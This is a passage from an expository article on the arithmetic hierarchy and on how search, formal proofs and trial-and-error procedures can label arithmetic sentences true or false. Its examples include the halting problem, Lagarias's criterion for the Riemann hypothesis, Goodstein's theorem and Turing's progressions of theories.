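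### How much is missing?

A procedure could miss infinitely many sentences and still miss only a tiny share of the total. The best-known result of this kind concerns whether programs halt, where "P halts" is Σ1 and "P never halts" is Π1.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines, the simple model computers from Turing's 1936 work. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Its program has n states, and for each state and symbol an instruction fixes what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next, which can be "halt". There are (4(n + 1))^(2n) such programs, which is 64 for one state and 20,736 for two. In this version the tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the computation stops but doesn't count as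 halted.

Their procedure runs an n-state program for at most n steps and answers if the program halts or the head falls off the tape before any state repeats. It is never wrong, and the share of n-state programs it answers for tends to 100% as n grows.

Almost every program in this model fails to halt because its head runs off the edge of the tape. As long as a program keeps entering new states, its next move is as likely to be left as right, so over all programs the head behaves like a random walk. A program with many states is unlikely to return to an old one early on. Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk reaches the edge with probability 1. Exactly half of all programs fall off at the first step. For large n, about five eighths have fallen off by the third step and eleven sixteenths by the fifth.

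Hamkins and Miasnikov say they find the dependence on the tape unsatisfactory. Their proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because such a tape has no edge. They asked whether the conclusion still holds in that case, and *Generic case completeness* (2016) lists the question as open. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove a much weaker result for two-way tapes. A program never halts if none of its instructions leads to "halt", and the share of such programs is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%.

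The share also depends on what counts as a program. Hamkins and Miasnikov give the example of C++, where most texts contain syntax errors and don't compile. If these texts count as programs that compute nothing, almost every program is trivial. Excluding them at the start can change the share completely, although the language can still do exactly the same things. One can also number the hard cases 10, 100, 1,000 and so on and fill the gaps with easy ones, which makes the hard cases as rare as one likes without making any of them easier.

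Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, therefore look at programming languages that do not waste space in this way. For any other language, there must be a program that translates it into the given one while adding at most a fixed number of bits to each program's length. For each such language there is a positive constant c such that every algorithm that never gives a wrong answer leaves more than a fraction c of the programs up to length n unanswered, once n is large enough.

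The proof uses a family of sentences for which almost all labels are missing. Call a string of bits compressible if a program less than half as long prints it. "This string is not compressible" is Π1 because it says that, for every program less than half as long as the string and every number of steps, the program has not printed the string after that many steps. Nearly all of these sentences are true. For example, fewer than 2^50 programs are shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one in 10^15 of the 100-bit strings is compressible.

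Yet a sound labeler marks only finitely many sentences of the form "this string is not compressible" as "true". If it marked infinitely many, a program could run the labeler until it marked such a sentence "true" for a string of more than a million bits, and then print that string. This program contains the text of the labeler, the number one million and a few instructions. Unless the labeler is enormous, the program is far shorter than half a million bits, so the string is compressible and the label was wrong. If the labeler is enormous, replacing one million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction.

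In the languages that Bienvenu and colleagues consider, translating the compressibility questions into halting questions adds only a fixed number of bits. If it adds c bits, the hard programs make up at least roughly 1/2^c of the programs of every large length. But on the one-way tape, the share of hard programs tends to zero, because the programs that fall off the end far outnumber them.

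## Restating a sentence at a lower level

Bounding the inner quantifiers was enough to lower Goldbach's conjecture from Π3 to Π1. Other sentences need a serious theorem before anyone can restate them with fewer quantifiers. If someone proves that a Π2 sentence is equivalent to a certain Π1 sentence, a search that finds a counterexample to the Π1 sentence can label both "false". Search cannot in general give that label to a Π2 sentence as written. By the hierarchy theorem, no program can find an equivalent Π1 sentence for every Π2 sentence, so mathematicians have to look for restatements case by case.

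### Which equivalences count

Having the same truth value in the standard model is too weak a criterion for equivalence, because it makes every sentence equivalent to either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, and a labeler would have to know the sentence's truth value to choose between them. A useful equivalence is one that someone can prove without first determining whether the sentence is true.

Cantone and colleagues therefore ask for a proof of the equivalence in a stated theory. They use Robinson arithmetic (Q), a weak theory with the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but no induction. Their example is the Π1 sentence "for all x, 0 + x = x". Q's axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), which let Q prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and every other numerical instance. Q cannot prove the general sentence, because its axioms also hold in structures where the sentence fails.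 One such structure adds two objects a and b to the ordinary numbers, makes each its own successor, and sets x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, so 0 + a is b, not a.

Q also cannot prove that "for all x, 0 + x = x" is equivalent to any Σ1 sentence. If it did, the Σ1 sentence would be true, because "for all x, 0 + x = x" is true and Q proves only truths. The Σ1 sentence would then have a witness, which Q can verify, so Q would prove the Σ1 sentence. By the equivalence, Q would also prove "for all x, 0 + x = x", which it does not.

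PA proves the sentence in two lines by induction, so in PA it is equivalent to 0 = 0. The lowest level at which a sentence can be restated therefore depends on the theory. The argument about witnesses works for any sound theory that contains Q. In such a theory, a true Π1 sentence is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, which a search can confirm, only if the theory proves it.

Provable equivalence also has a trivial case. As Dean and Naibo note, a theory that proves a sentence also proves that the sentence is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Lipton (2009), in *Arithmetic Hierarchy and P=NP*, makes the same point about the four color theorem and asks how low one can place a theorem without using its proof. In the comments, Timothy Chow suggests a stricter rule that allows only the rules of logic and no axioms of arithmetic. The trivial case does no harm to labeling, since a proved sentence already has its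 label.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... and extends to all complex numbers s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. His conjecture is about complex numbers, so as stated it isn't a sentence of arithmetic. According to Dean and Naibo, Turing observed in 1939 that it can be restated as a Π2 sentence, and Georg Kreisel restated it as a Π1 sentence in the 1950s.

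Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, found a version that anyone can try on a calculator. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every n from 1 upwards satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) · ln H(n).

For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. On the right, H(12) is about 3.103, its exponential is about 22.269 and its logarithm about 1.132, which gives 3.103 + 25.219, or about 28.32. The inequality holds, but not by much. Numbers with few divisors pass easily:

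| n | σ(n) | Right side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 28 | about 28.32 |
| 13 | 14 | about 31.00 |
| 5,040 | 19,344 | about 19,836 |

The proof relies on theorems by Guy Robin about how large σ(n) can get. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, Robin's bound proves the inequality for every n from 5,041 upwards, and a computer check covers the smaller values. If the hypothesis is false, the inequality fails for infinitely many n. Finding a single n where the inequality fails would therefore be enough to label both the inequality and the Riemann hypothesis "false".

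Showing that the inequality is Π1 takes some care because the right side usually has infinitely many decimals. Lipton first claimed that a program could easily compare the two sides for each n. A reader objected that the right side might be extremely close to a whole number, and that if the two sides were exactly equal, no number of digits would show it. Lipton fixed this by testing all n at higher and higher precision. If σ(n) is larger than the right side, a calculation to enough digits will show it. The sentence therefore becomes "for every n and every k, a calculation to k digits does not show σ(n) to be larger", which is Π1 because its two "for every" quantifiers count as one.

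An older version avoids the problem by using only fractions. Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson published it in 1976, Davis (2017), in *Riemann Hypothesis as Pi-0-1 arithmetic proposition*, restates it in a few lines, and Nayebi (2023), in *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, goes through the proof. It says that every n from 1 upwards satisfies

(H(δ(n)) − n²/2)² < 36n³.

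The number δ(n) is the product, over all m below n, of the least common multiple of 1, 2, ..., m. For n = 4 this is 1 · 2 · 6 = 12, so the inequality uses H(12) again and compares about 24 with 2,304. Exact arithmetic decides each case, but n = 10 already requires adding about 460 trillion fractions.

Restatements at the same level can therefore differ enormously in how far a search gets. A search using the divisor version can skip most numbers. MacArevey (2026) shows in a preprint, *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers*, that the right side of the inequality divided by n always grows with n. So if the inequality fails at n, it also fails at any smaller k for which σ(k)/k is at least as large as σ(n)/n, because the bound on σ(k)/k is lower. The first failure must therefore be a superabundant number, meaning one whose ratio σ(n)/n is larger than that of every smaller number;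 12 is superabundant, but 13 isn't. Lagarias notes that if the Riemann hypothesis is false, the inequality must also fail at some colossally abundant number, a still narrower class with only 22 members up to 10^18. Any counterexample would still have to be very large.

A label obtained through an equivalence is only as reliable as the proof of that equivalence. Morrison's *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH* sets the proof of one such equivalence as a challenge for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and lists the challenge as unsolved.

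Dean and Naibo also mention efforts to find a restatement of the Riemann hypothesis that is Σ1 as well as Π1. If PA proved both equivalences, PA would settle the hypothesis, because a witness for the Σ1 version would prove the hypothesis and a counterexample to the Π1 version would refute it. Dean and Naibo knew of no such result as of 2024.

### Putting a limit on the search

The Collatz conjecture is Π2 as written because it sets no limit on how many steps a path may take to reach 1. The sentence "every starting number n reaches 1 within 10n steps" is Π1, because a program can test it for any given n by computing the first 10n steps of its path. The sentence is still Π1 if 10n is replaced by 2^n or any other limit that a program can compute from n.

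But the sentence with the limit is stronger than the Collatz conjecture. With a limit of 3n steps it is false, because 27 needs 111 steps to reach 1 and the limit allows only 81. This is not evidence against the conjecture, since 27 does reach 1. A counterexample to the limited sentence would refute the conjecture only if someone proved that every path that reaches 1 does so within the limit, and no such proof is known for any limit.

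The limit on the number of steps has to be one that we already know exists for every n, as 10n does. We can't use the number of steps the path actually needs. A program can find that number by running the path and counting, but it gives an answer for every n only if the conjecture is true.

The sentence "every number x has a prime above it" is also Π2 as written, but Euclid's proof gives a limit on how large that prime needs to be. No number from 2 to x divides x! + 1, so every prime factor of x! + 1 is larger than x, and there is always a prime above x that is at most x! + 1. Adding this limit to the sentence makes it Π1, and the new sentence is provably equivalent to the original.

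### Labels that transfer in one direction

If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, a label for one can still determine the label for the other. If A is true, so is B, and if B is false, so is A. But if A is false, the implication doesn't determine whether B is true.

Arbital gives the example "for every prime x, 4x + 1 is prime". If this Π1 sentence were true, 4x + 1 would always be a prime larger than x. Search refutes it at the first prime, since 4 · 2 + 1 = 9 = 3 · 3. The refutation only shows that 4x + 1 is not a reliable way to find a larger prime, and a larger prime does always exist.

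Replacing a Π2 sentence with a stronger Π1 sentence doesn't help a labeler that only searches. A search can show that the Π1 sentence is false, but the Π2 sentence may still be true. If the Π1 sentence is true, the Π2 sentence is too, but showing that the Π1 sentence is true requires a proof.

A stronger Σ1 sentence is more useful, because a search can confirm it if it is true, and the original sentence must then be true as well. For example, the negation of the Collatz conjecture is Σ2 as written, but it follows from the Σ1 sentence "some path enters a loop that doesn't contain 1", so finding such a loop would disprove the conjecture.

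The improved lower bound for cap sets was found in a similar way. Dean and Naibo explain that the bound concerns infinitely many grids of increasing dimension, so checking them one by one would never establish it. The search instead found one finite object from which a known construction builds large cap sets in higher dimensions. The claim that this object exists is Σ1 and implies the bound.

### Problems reduced to a finite check

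The ternary Goldbach conjecture states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It is Π1, so a search for counterexamples could refute it but not prove it. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that it holds for all odd numbers beyond some point. Later work found an explicit number N for that point, which made the conjecture provably equivalent to the Δ0 sentence "every odd number from 7 to N is the sum of three primes". A program that checks these numbers must end with "true" or "false".

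Both labels were now reachable in principle, but not in practice. An early value of N had about 6.8 million digits, and by 2002 N was still around 10^1346. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof covers all odd numbers from 10^27 up, and Helfgott and David Platt checked the odd numbers up to more than 8.8 × 10^30 by computer.

The search for counterexamples to the ordinary Goldbach conjecture had already shown that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes, so the check of the ternary conjecture did not have to test odd numbers one by one. An odd number is a sum of three primes if subtracting some prime from it leaves an even number in this range. A list of primes with gaps smaller than 4 × 10^18 supplies such a prime for every odd number in the check, and it needs only a few trillion entries. The Δ0 sentence labeled by the earlier search therefore helped settle the ternary conjecture.

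A finite check needs a limit proved in advance, and Dean and Naibo discuss a problem that had none. The problem is whether there is an m such that every coloring of the numbers from 1 to m in red and blue leaves three numbers of one color with a² + b² = c². For any fixed m the question is finite, and Heule and colleagues answered it in 2016 with a program that decides large logical formulas. Some coloring avoids all such triples for m = 7,824, but none does for m = 7,825. The second result came with a certificate of more than 200 terabytes. But "there is such an m" is Σ1. If that sentence had been false, the program would have tried larger and larger m without ever labeling it.

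### P ≠ NP and Collatz

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution within such a limit. SAT is the NP problem of deciding whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of truth values for its variables. P = NP if and only if some program solves SAT within such a limit.

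Lipton uses this to write P ≠ NP as a Π2 sentence: for every program x and exponent c, there is an input y on which x, stopped after (length of y)^c steps, has given a wrong answer about SAT or no answer. A computer can check any proposed y by running x for that many steps and trying every assignment of truth values to the variables in y. P = NP is the negation, so it is Σ2.

A limit on y would again produce a Π1 sentence. Lipton considers the limit 2^(2^(|x| + c)), where |x| is the length of the program. If every program makes a mistake below this limit, then P ≠ NP. If infinitely many programs make no mistake below it, then circuits of size roughly n^(log n) solve SAT for infinitely many input lengths n. Lipton calls this a nightmare, but it would not refute P ≠ NP.

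Lipton did not know whether P ≠ NP or P = NP has a Π1 equivalent. The post mentions a rumor from the 1980s that P = NP has one, which was never substantiated, and a similar claim from around 2002 that its proponents withdrew. Fifteen years after the post, Dean and Naibo wrote that P ≠ NP and the Collatz conjecture "at present seem to be intrinsically" Π2. For Collatz, they cite Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon, who proved in 2007 that no Π1 formula captures the corresponding question for a family of similar rules. That result leaves open whether the Collatz conjecture itself has a Π1 equivalent.

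It would be very hard to prove that either P ≠ NP or the Collatz conjecture has no lower equivalent in a theory such as ZFC, because the proof would also show that the sentence is independent of that theory. If ZFC proved P ≠ NP, the sentence would be equivalent in ZFC to 0 = 0, and if ZFC refuted it, to 0 = 1. The same is true of Collatz. Nobody has proved either sentence independent of ZFC.

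## Formal proofs as a source of labels

A program that lists all the proofs in a formal theory can label sentences. It labels a sentence "true" when it finds a proof of the sentence and "false" when it finds a proof of the negation. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1938) imagines every proof as the result of a search through such a list, in which "ingenuity is replaced by patience".

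Formal proofs can provide both "true" and "false" labels at every level of the hierarchy. The sentence "some x has x · x = 7" can't be labeled by search, but PA proves that no such x exists, so the sentence is labeled "false". Euclid's proof gives the label "true" to the Π2 sentence "every number has a prime above it", and Zhang's theorem on prime gaps gives the same label to a Σ3 sentence. Only sentences independent of the theory remain unlabeled.

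The program can never safely give up on a sentence, because no computable function of a sentence's length limits the length of its shortest proof, even for proofs that use only the rules of logic. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes this result as an exercise. If such a function existed, a program could decide which sentences are provable in logic by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

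### Speed for Σ1, coverage for Π1

Search already finds every true Σ1 sentence, so proofs don't extend coverage of them. Even Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves them all because, as Cantone and colleagues point out, Q can verify any witness.

But a proof can be much faster than a search for a witness. Euclid's argument proves "there is a prime above 2^(2^1000)" in a few lines, while a program that counts up from 0 would have to pass a number with more than 10^300 digits to reach one.

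Proofs are the main source of labels for true Π1 sentences, because testing cases never establishes that such a sentence is true, however long the search goes without a counterexample. A proof is also a certificate that anyone can check.

### What has to be trusted

Checking a proof shows that its last line follows from the axioms, but not that this line is true. Gottlob Frege's axioms for mathematics turned out to be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a labeler based on one would mark every sentence both "true" and "false". How much one has to assume about a theory to conclude that a theorem is true depends on the theorem's level. Below, T is any theory that contains Q and whose axioms a program can recognize.

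If T is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. Suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence, "every number has property P". Then "n lacks P" is a true Δ0 sentence for some number n, so T proves it. But T also proves "n has P", as a special case of its theorem, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. Let Con(PA) be the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", which is true if and only if PA is consistent. Assume PA is consistent. Then PA does not prove Con(PA), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It follows that adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA) by contradiction. But the new theory proves the false Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". A labeler based on this theory wrongly marks that sentence "true" and Con(PA) "false".

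The same theory proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel called a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, separately for each number 0, 1, 2, …, that that number lacks the property. The Π1 sentences the theory proves are still true, by the argument above.

Labels based on Σ1 theorems need a stronger assumption than consistency, namely Σ1-soundness, which means that T proves no false Σ1 sentence. Alternatively, the labeler can wait to assign the label until a search finds a witness, meaning a number with the stated property. The label is then correct whatever T is, but labeling is no longer faster than searching. For Pólya's conjecture, the label "false" depended on the axioms behind Haselgrove's proof until Lehman found an explicit counterexample.

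If T is Σ1-sound, its Π2 theorems are also true. Suppose T proves the Π2 sentence "for every x there is a y such that ...". For each number k, T then proves the Σ1 sentence "there is a y such that ..." with k in place of x. These Σ1 sentences are all true because T is Σ1-sound, so the Π2 sentence is true. By the same argument, if T proves no false Σn sentence, then all its Πn+1 theorems are true.

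It doesn't guarantee the Σ2 theorems. "PA is Σ1-sound" is itself a Π2 sentence, since it amounts to "for every PA proof of a Σ1 sentence there is a witness for that sentence". Add its negation, a false Σ2 sentence, to PA. The resulting theory is still Σ1-sound. To see why, suppose it proved a false Σ1 sentence S:

1. PA together with the true sentence "not S" would then prove that PA is Σ1-sound.
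2. If PA is Σ1-sound and S is false, PA does not prove S, so PA plus "not S" is consistent.
3. PA plus "not S" can carry out step 2, so it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, because the theory has only true axioms and is therefore consistent.

Each theorem yields a label for itself and the opposite label for its negation:

| Level of the theorem | Labels that depend on it | What guarantees them |
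| --- | --- | --- |
| Π1 | "true" for a Π1 sentence, "false" for a Σ1 sentence | T is consistent |
| Σ1 | "true" for a Σ1 sentence, "false" for a Π1 sentence | T is Σ1-sound, or a search finds a witness |
| Π2 | "true" for a Π2 sentence, "false" for a Σ2 sentence | T is Σ1-sound |
| Σ2 | "true" for a Σ2 sentence, "false" for a Π2 sentence | T proves no false Σ2 sentence |

Most mathematicians accept that every theorem of PA is true, because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic preserve truth. Stronger theories are more open to doubt. Turing based one of his constructions on the system P, and wrote that we do not know whether all the number-theoretic theorems it proves are true.

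### The true sentences that no theory reaches

For every sound labeler, the diagonal argument produced a true Π1 sentence that the labeler misses. The same result holds for a theory T that is only assumed to be consistent. Let G be a Π1 sentence that is true exactly when T does not prove it, and for which T proves this equivalence. If T proved G, some number would code the proof, and T could verify this by calculation. T would then also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G, and G is true. Gödel's first theorem therefore means that for every consistent theory, some true Π1 sentence never gets the label "true".

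G may even get the label "false", as it does when T is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). For each consistent T, J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence that gets neither label. In effect, it states that for every proof of it there is a shorter proof of its negation.

Some such sentences are easier to ignore in practice than others. The textbook points out that the Gödel sentence for PA is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in the natural numbers, but the equation is so complicated that nobody would have considered it without Gödel's theorem. Con(PA) is easier to care about, since anyone who relies on PA hopes it is true. According to the textbook, logicians knew only artificial unprovable sentences until the 1960s. They have since found more natural ones, including Goodstein's theorem.

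### When independence settles the matter

A proof that a Π1 sentence is independent of T also shows that the sentence is true. If it were false, it would have a counterexample that T could verify by calculation, so T would refute it. This argument uses only the fact that T does not refute the sentence. Similarly, a Σ1 sentence independent of T must be false, since T proves every true Σ1 sentence.

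A proof that PA cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture would therefore prove the conjecture, and the same kind of proof for Lagarias's inequality would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

This doesn't get around Gödel's theorem, because someone still has to prove the independence. "T does not refute Goldbach's conjecture" is itself a Π1 sentence, namely that no number codes a proof in T of the conjecture's negation. Any theory that contains PA and proves this sentence also proves Goldbach's conjecture, by the argument just given. The label then comes from an ordinary proof in that theory, and trusting it requires trusting that the theory is consistent. A program also cannot list the Π1 sentences that T does not refute. If T is Σ1-sound, these are exactly the true Π1 sentences, which no program can list.

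Proving that a sentence is independent of PA can add little to what is already known about its truth value, as with Con(PA). Con(PA) is Π1, so its independence from PA implies that it is true. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that PA does not prove a particular sentence already shows that PA is consistent. Any proof that Con(PA) is independent must therefore assume or prove Con(PA).

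Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... with ω, ω + 1 and so on. According to the survey *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, nearly everyone regards all his methods as elementary except the principle that a sequence of ordinals below a certain ordinal, ε0, cannot decrease forever.

For Π2 sentences, independence does not reveal the truth value. Goodstein's theorem is the Π2 sentence that for every starting number there is a step at which the following sequence reaches 0. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second step rewrites the result with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4, which is 2^2, continues with 26 (3^3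 − 1), 41 and 60, and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0.

Goodstein proved this in 1944 by assigning each number in the sequence an ordinal below ε0 so that the ordinals keep decreasing. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove the theorem. PA doesn't refute it either, since the theorem is true and PA proves only truths. PA does prove each instance, such as "the sequence from 4 reaches 0", because each instance is a true Σ1 sentence.

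Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence that is independent of PA, but other independent Π2 sentences are false. One example is "for every z, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", which is the negation of Con(PA) with an unused quantifier in front. The argument for Π1 sentences fails here because PA cannot verify a counterexample to a Π2 sentence by calculation. If the Goodstein sequence from some number n never reached 0, the statement that it never does would be a true Π1 sentence, and PA does not prove all true Π1 sentences. A proof that PA cannot settle the twin prime conjecture would therefore not tell us whether the conjecture is true.

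### Adding consistency axioms

One reply is to keep extending the theory. Anyone who trusts PA should also accept Con(PA), so we can add it as an axiom, then add the consistency of the larger theory, and so on. Let PAω be PA with the consistency axioms from all the finite steps. Adding the consistency of PAω gives PAω+1.

By Turing's 1939 completeness theorem, for every true Π1 sentence there is a description of this series under which PAω+1 proves it. The description matters because the last axiom refers to a particular program that lists the axioms of PAω.

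The trick is easiest to see in a version that needs no series, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*. To apply it to Goldbach's conjecture, let A be a program that lists the axioms of PA and tests one more even number after each axiom. If A finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. PA proves that if the theory listed by A is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 among the axioms. So PA plus "the theory listed by A is consistent" proves Goldbach's conjecture.

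If Goldbach's conjecture is true, A lists exactly the axioms of PA, and the added sentence expresses the consistency of PA. But trusting PA gives us no reason to accept the sentence in this form, because we would first have to know that A never lists 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the conjecture.

Turing built the test into the description of the series instead. The nth theory is the usual one as long as no counterexample has appeared. If one appears, the description inserts a theory that proves the consistency of the whole series. The series would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. PAω+1 has the consistency of the series as an axiom, so it can prove that there is no counterexample. The proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms added before that one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only reason to go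 as far as ω + 1 is that ω is the first step whose description can include such a test.

Turing saw this and called the theorem "of no value". He noted that one could use it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, if it is true, but only by assuming its truth when choosing the description.

### Reflection and the higher levels

Turing also wanted to reach Π2 sentences, so he used a version of local reflection, which adds to a theory T the axiom "if T proves S, then S" for each sentence S. He expected his series to be complete but could not prove it, and Feferman showed in 1962 that it is not. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) states that repeated consistency axioms and repeated local reflection over PA both prove exactly what PA proves with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms.

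If everything T proves follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, the same is true after adding local reflection, whose axioms have the form "if T proves S, then S". If T does not prove S, then "T does not prove S" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. If T does prove S, then S follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, and so does the axiom.

PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, even with a true Π1 sentence added as an axiom. The number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0, as a function of its starting value, grows faster than any function computed by a program that PA proves always stops. Suppose PA together with a true Π1 sentence P proved the theorem. Then PA alone would prove that for every n, either the sequence from n reaches 0 or P has a counterexample. A program could search for both at once, and PA would prove that it always stops. Since P has no counterexample,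 the program would always find the number of steps, which contradicts the growth rate.

Uniform reflection is stronger. For each formula F, it adds "for every x, if T proves F(x), then F(x)". Applying it once to PA proves Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0", and uniform reflection turns this into "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". Local reflection would give this conclusion only for one n at a time.

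Feferman's completeness theorem uses the stronger principle, uniform reflection, and covers the true sentences of every level. Pakhomov and colleagues showed that, with a suitable description, a series of ω + 1 steps is enough for any true Π3 sentence, and that some true Π2 sentences need that many. For Π5 sentences the number is ω² + 1, where ω² stands for infinitely many runs of length ω, one after another.

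Turing hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the number of steps needed to prove it. Pakhomov and colleagues consider Feferman's theorem a negative result for this idea, because a fixed limit on the length covers all of arithmetic. With a freely chosen description, the length mostly reflects the sentence's level rather than how hard it is to prove.

### Why the choice of series takes the missing knowledge

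No single program can label every true Π1 sentence, so covering them all requires different descriptions for different sentences, and someone has to recognize which descriptions are good.

A description must represent a genuine ordinal, so that its steps cannot lead downwards forever. Otherwise, the theories built on it may be inconsistent, and a labeler that used inconsistent theories would mark every sentence both "true" and "false". Turing observed that judging that a formula represents an ordinal is equivalent to judging that a statement about numbers is true. The mailing-list post *Progressions of theories* quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who points out that someone who could always recognize genuine descriptions could determine the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic. No program can determine all those truth values, so none can recognize every genuine description.

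One can repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that programs can describe and still miss a true Π1 sentence, a result by Feferman and Clifford Spector that Franzen (2003) recalls in *Consistency of formal systems*. Getting all the truths requires contrived definitions of the axioms, like the program that tests even numbers.

In practice, mathematicians extend their theories with principles they find plausible for other reasons, such as axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist. The survey of natural theories quotes the set theorist John Steel's observation that the known natural ways of strengthening set theory never diverge in their arithmetical consequences. Some of these extensions contradict each other about infinite sets, yet labelers based on them would not give conflicting labels to a sentence of arithmetic. "Natural" has no precise definition, though, so this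 remains an observation about the theories people have studied. Artificial theories do conflict. For example, PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus the negation of Con(PA) are both consistent, but they lead to opposite labels for Con(PA).

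## Provisional labels and when they become final

A procedure that may never withdraw a label has to leave Goldbach's conjecture unlabeled until a proof or a counterexample is found. A procedure that may revise its labels can start with a provisional one. It labels a Σ1 sentence "false" while it searches for a witness, and switches to "true" if it finds one. If the sentence is true, the search finds a witness after finitely many tests, and if it is false, the first label was already correct. The label therefore changes at most once and ends up correct.

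For a Π1 sentence, the procedure starts with "true" and switches to "false" if it finds a counterexample. A program that checked Pólya's conjecture in order would have shown "true" through more than 906 million tests before switching to "false". Today, the same method gives "true" for Goldbach's conjecture and "false" for "there is an odd perfect number". Both labels may already be final, but we can't determine that from the program's output.

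Some sentences need a label that can change more than once. The label for "There is an odd perfect number, and Goldbach's conjecture is true" starts at "false". It changes to "true" if an odd perfect number appears, and back to "false" if a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture appears after that. This label never needs to change more than twice.

### A procedure for Σ2 sentences

A Σ2 sentence is true when some number b passes a test for every k. The program considers one candidate for b at a time, starting with 0, and tests it at k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, one test per stage. It shows "true" as long as the candidate passes. When the candidate fails a test, the program shows "false" for that stage and moves on to the next candidate.

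For the sentence "there are only finitely many Fermat primes", the candidate b stands for the claim that 2^(2^k) + 1 is composite for every k above b.

| Candidate b | Test that refutes it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | k = 1, because 5 is prime |
| 1 | k = 2, because 17 is prime |
| 2 | k = 3, because 257 is prime |
| 3 | k = 4, because 65,537 is prime |
| 4 | none found |

The label changes from "true" to "false" four times in the first 14 stages. It has been "true" at every later stage tested so far.

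If a Σ2 sentence is true, some smallest number w passes all its tests. Every smaller candidate fails a test, so the program reaches w after finitely many stages and shows "true" from then on. If the sentence is false, every candidate eventually fails, so the label returns to "false" infinitely often. It usually goes back to "true" between failures, in which case it never settles.

Jain, Martin and Stephan (2006), in *Absolute versus probabilistic classification in a logical setting*, stress the difference between failing to converge on an answer and converging on a wrong one. The Σ2 procedure never converges on a wrong label, but the label it shows at a given moment can be wrong nearly all the time. An example is the Σ2 sentence "there are only finitely many twin primes", which most mathematicians believe to be false. Candidate n is the claim that no pair of twin primes lies above n. It passes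 the tests at 0 through n automatically, so refuting it takes more than n tests. By the time the procedure has refuted its first thousand candidates, it has gone through more than half a million stages, showing "false" at exactly 1,000 of them and "true" at the rest, and the share of "false" keeps shrinking.

For a Π2 sentence, the program runs the procedure on the negation and swaps the labels. It then settles on "false" if the sentence is false and keeps returning to "true" if it is true.

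### Which classes settle in both directions

A set is Δ2 if both a Σ2 formula and a Π2 formula define it. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that these are exactly the sets for which some program's guesses about membership always settle on the right answer. So a program can settle on the right label for every sentence in a class if and only if the set of true sentences in that class is Δ2. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam studied the same kind of procedure in separate papers in 1965, Gold under the name "limiting recursion" and Putnam as "trial and error predicates".

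Suppose such a program exists. A sentence in the class is then true exactly when there is a stage after which every label for it is "true", which is a Σ2 condition. It is also true exactly when, for every stage, the program labels it "true" at some later stage, which is a Π2 condition. So the set of true sentences in the class is Δ2.

Conversely, suppose the set is Δ2. Then the claim that a given sentence is true has a Σ2 form, and so does the claim that it is false, because the negation of a Π2 formula is Σ2. A program can run the candidate procedure on both claims. The correct claim eventually keeps one candidate forever, while the candidates for the wrong claim grow without limit. If the program always shows the label whose current candidate is smaller, it shows the right label from some stage on.

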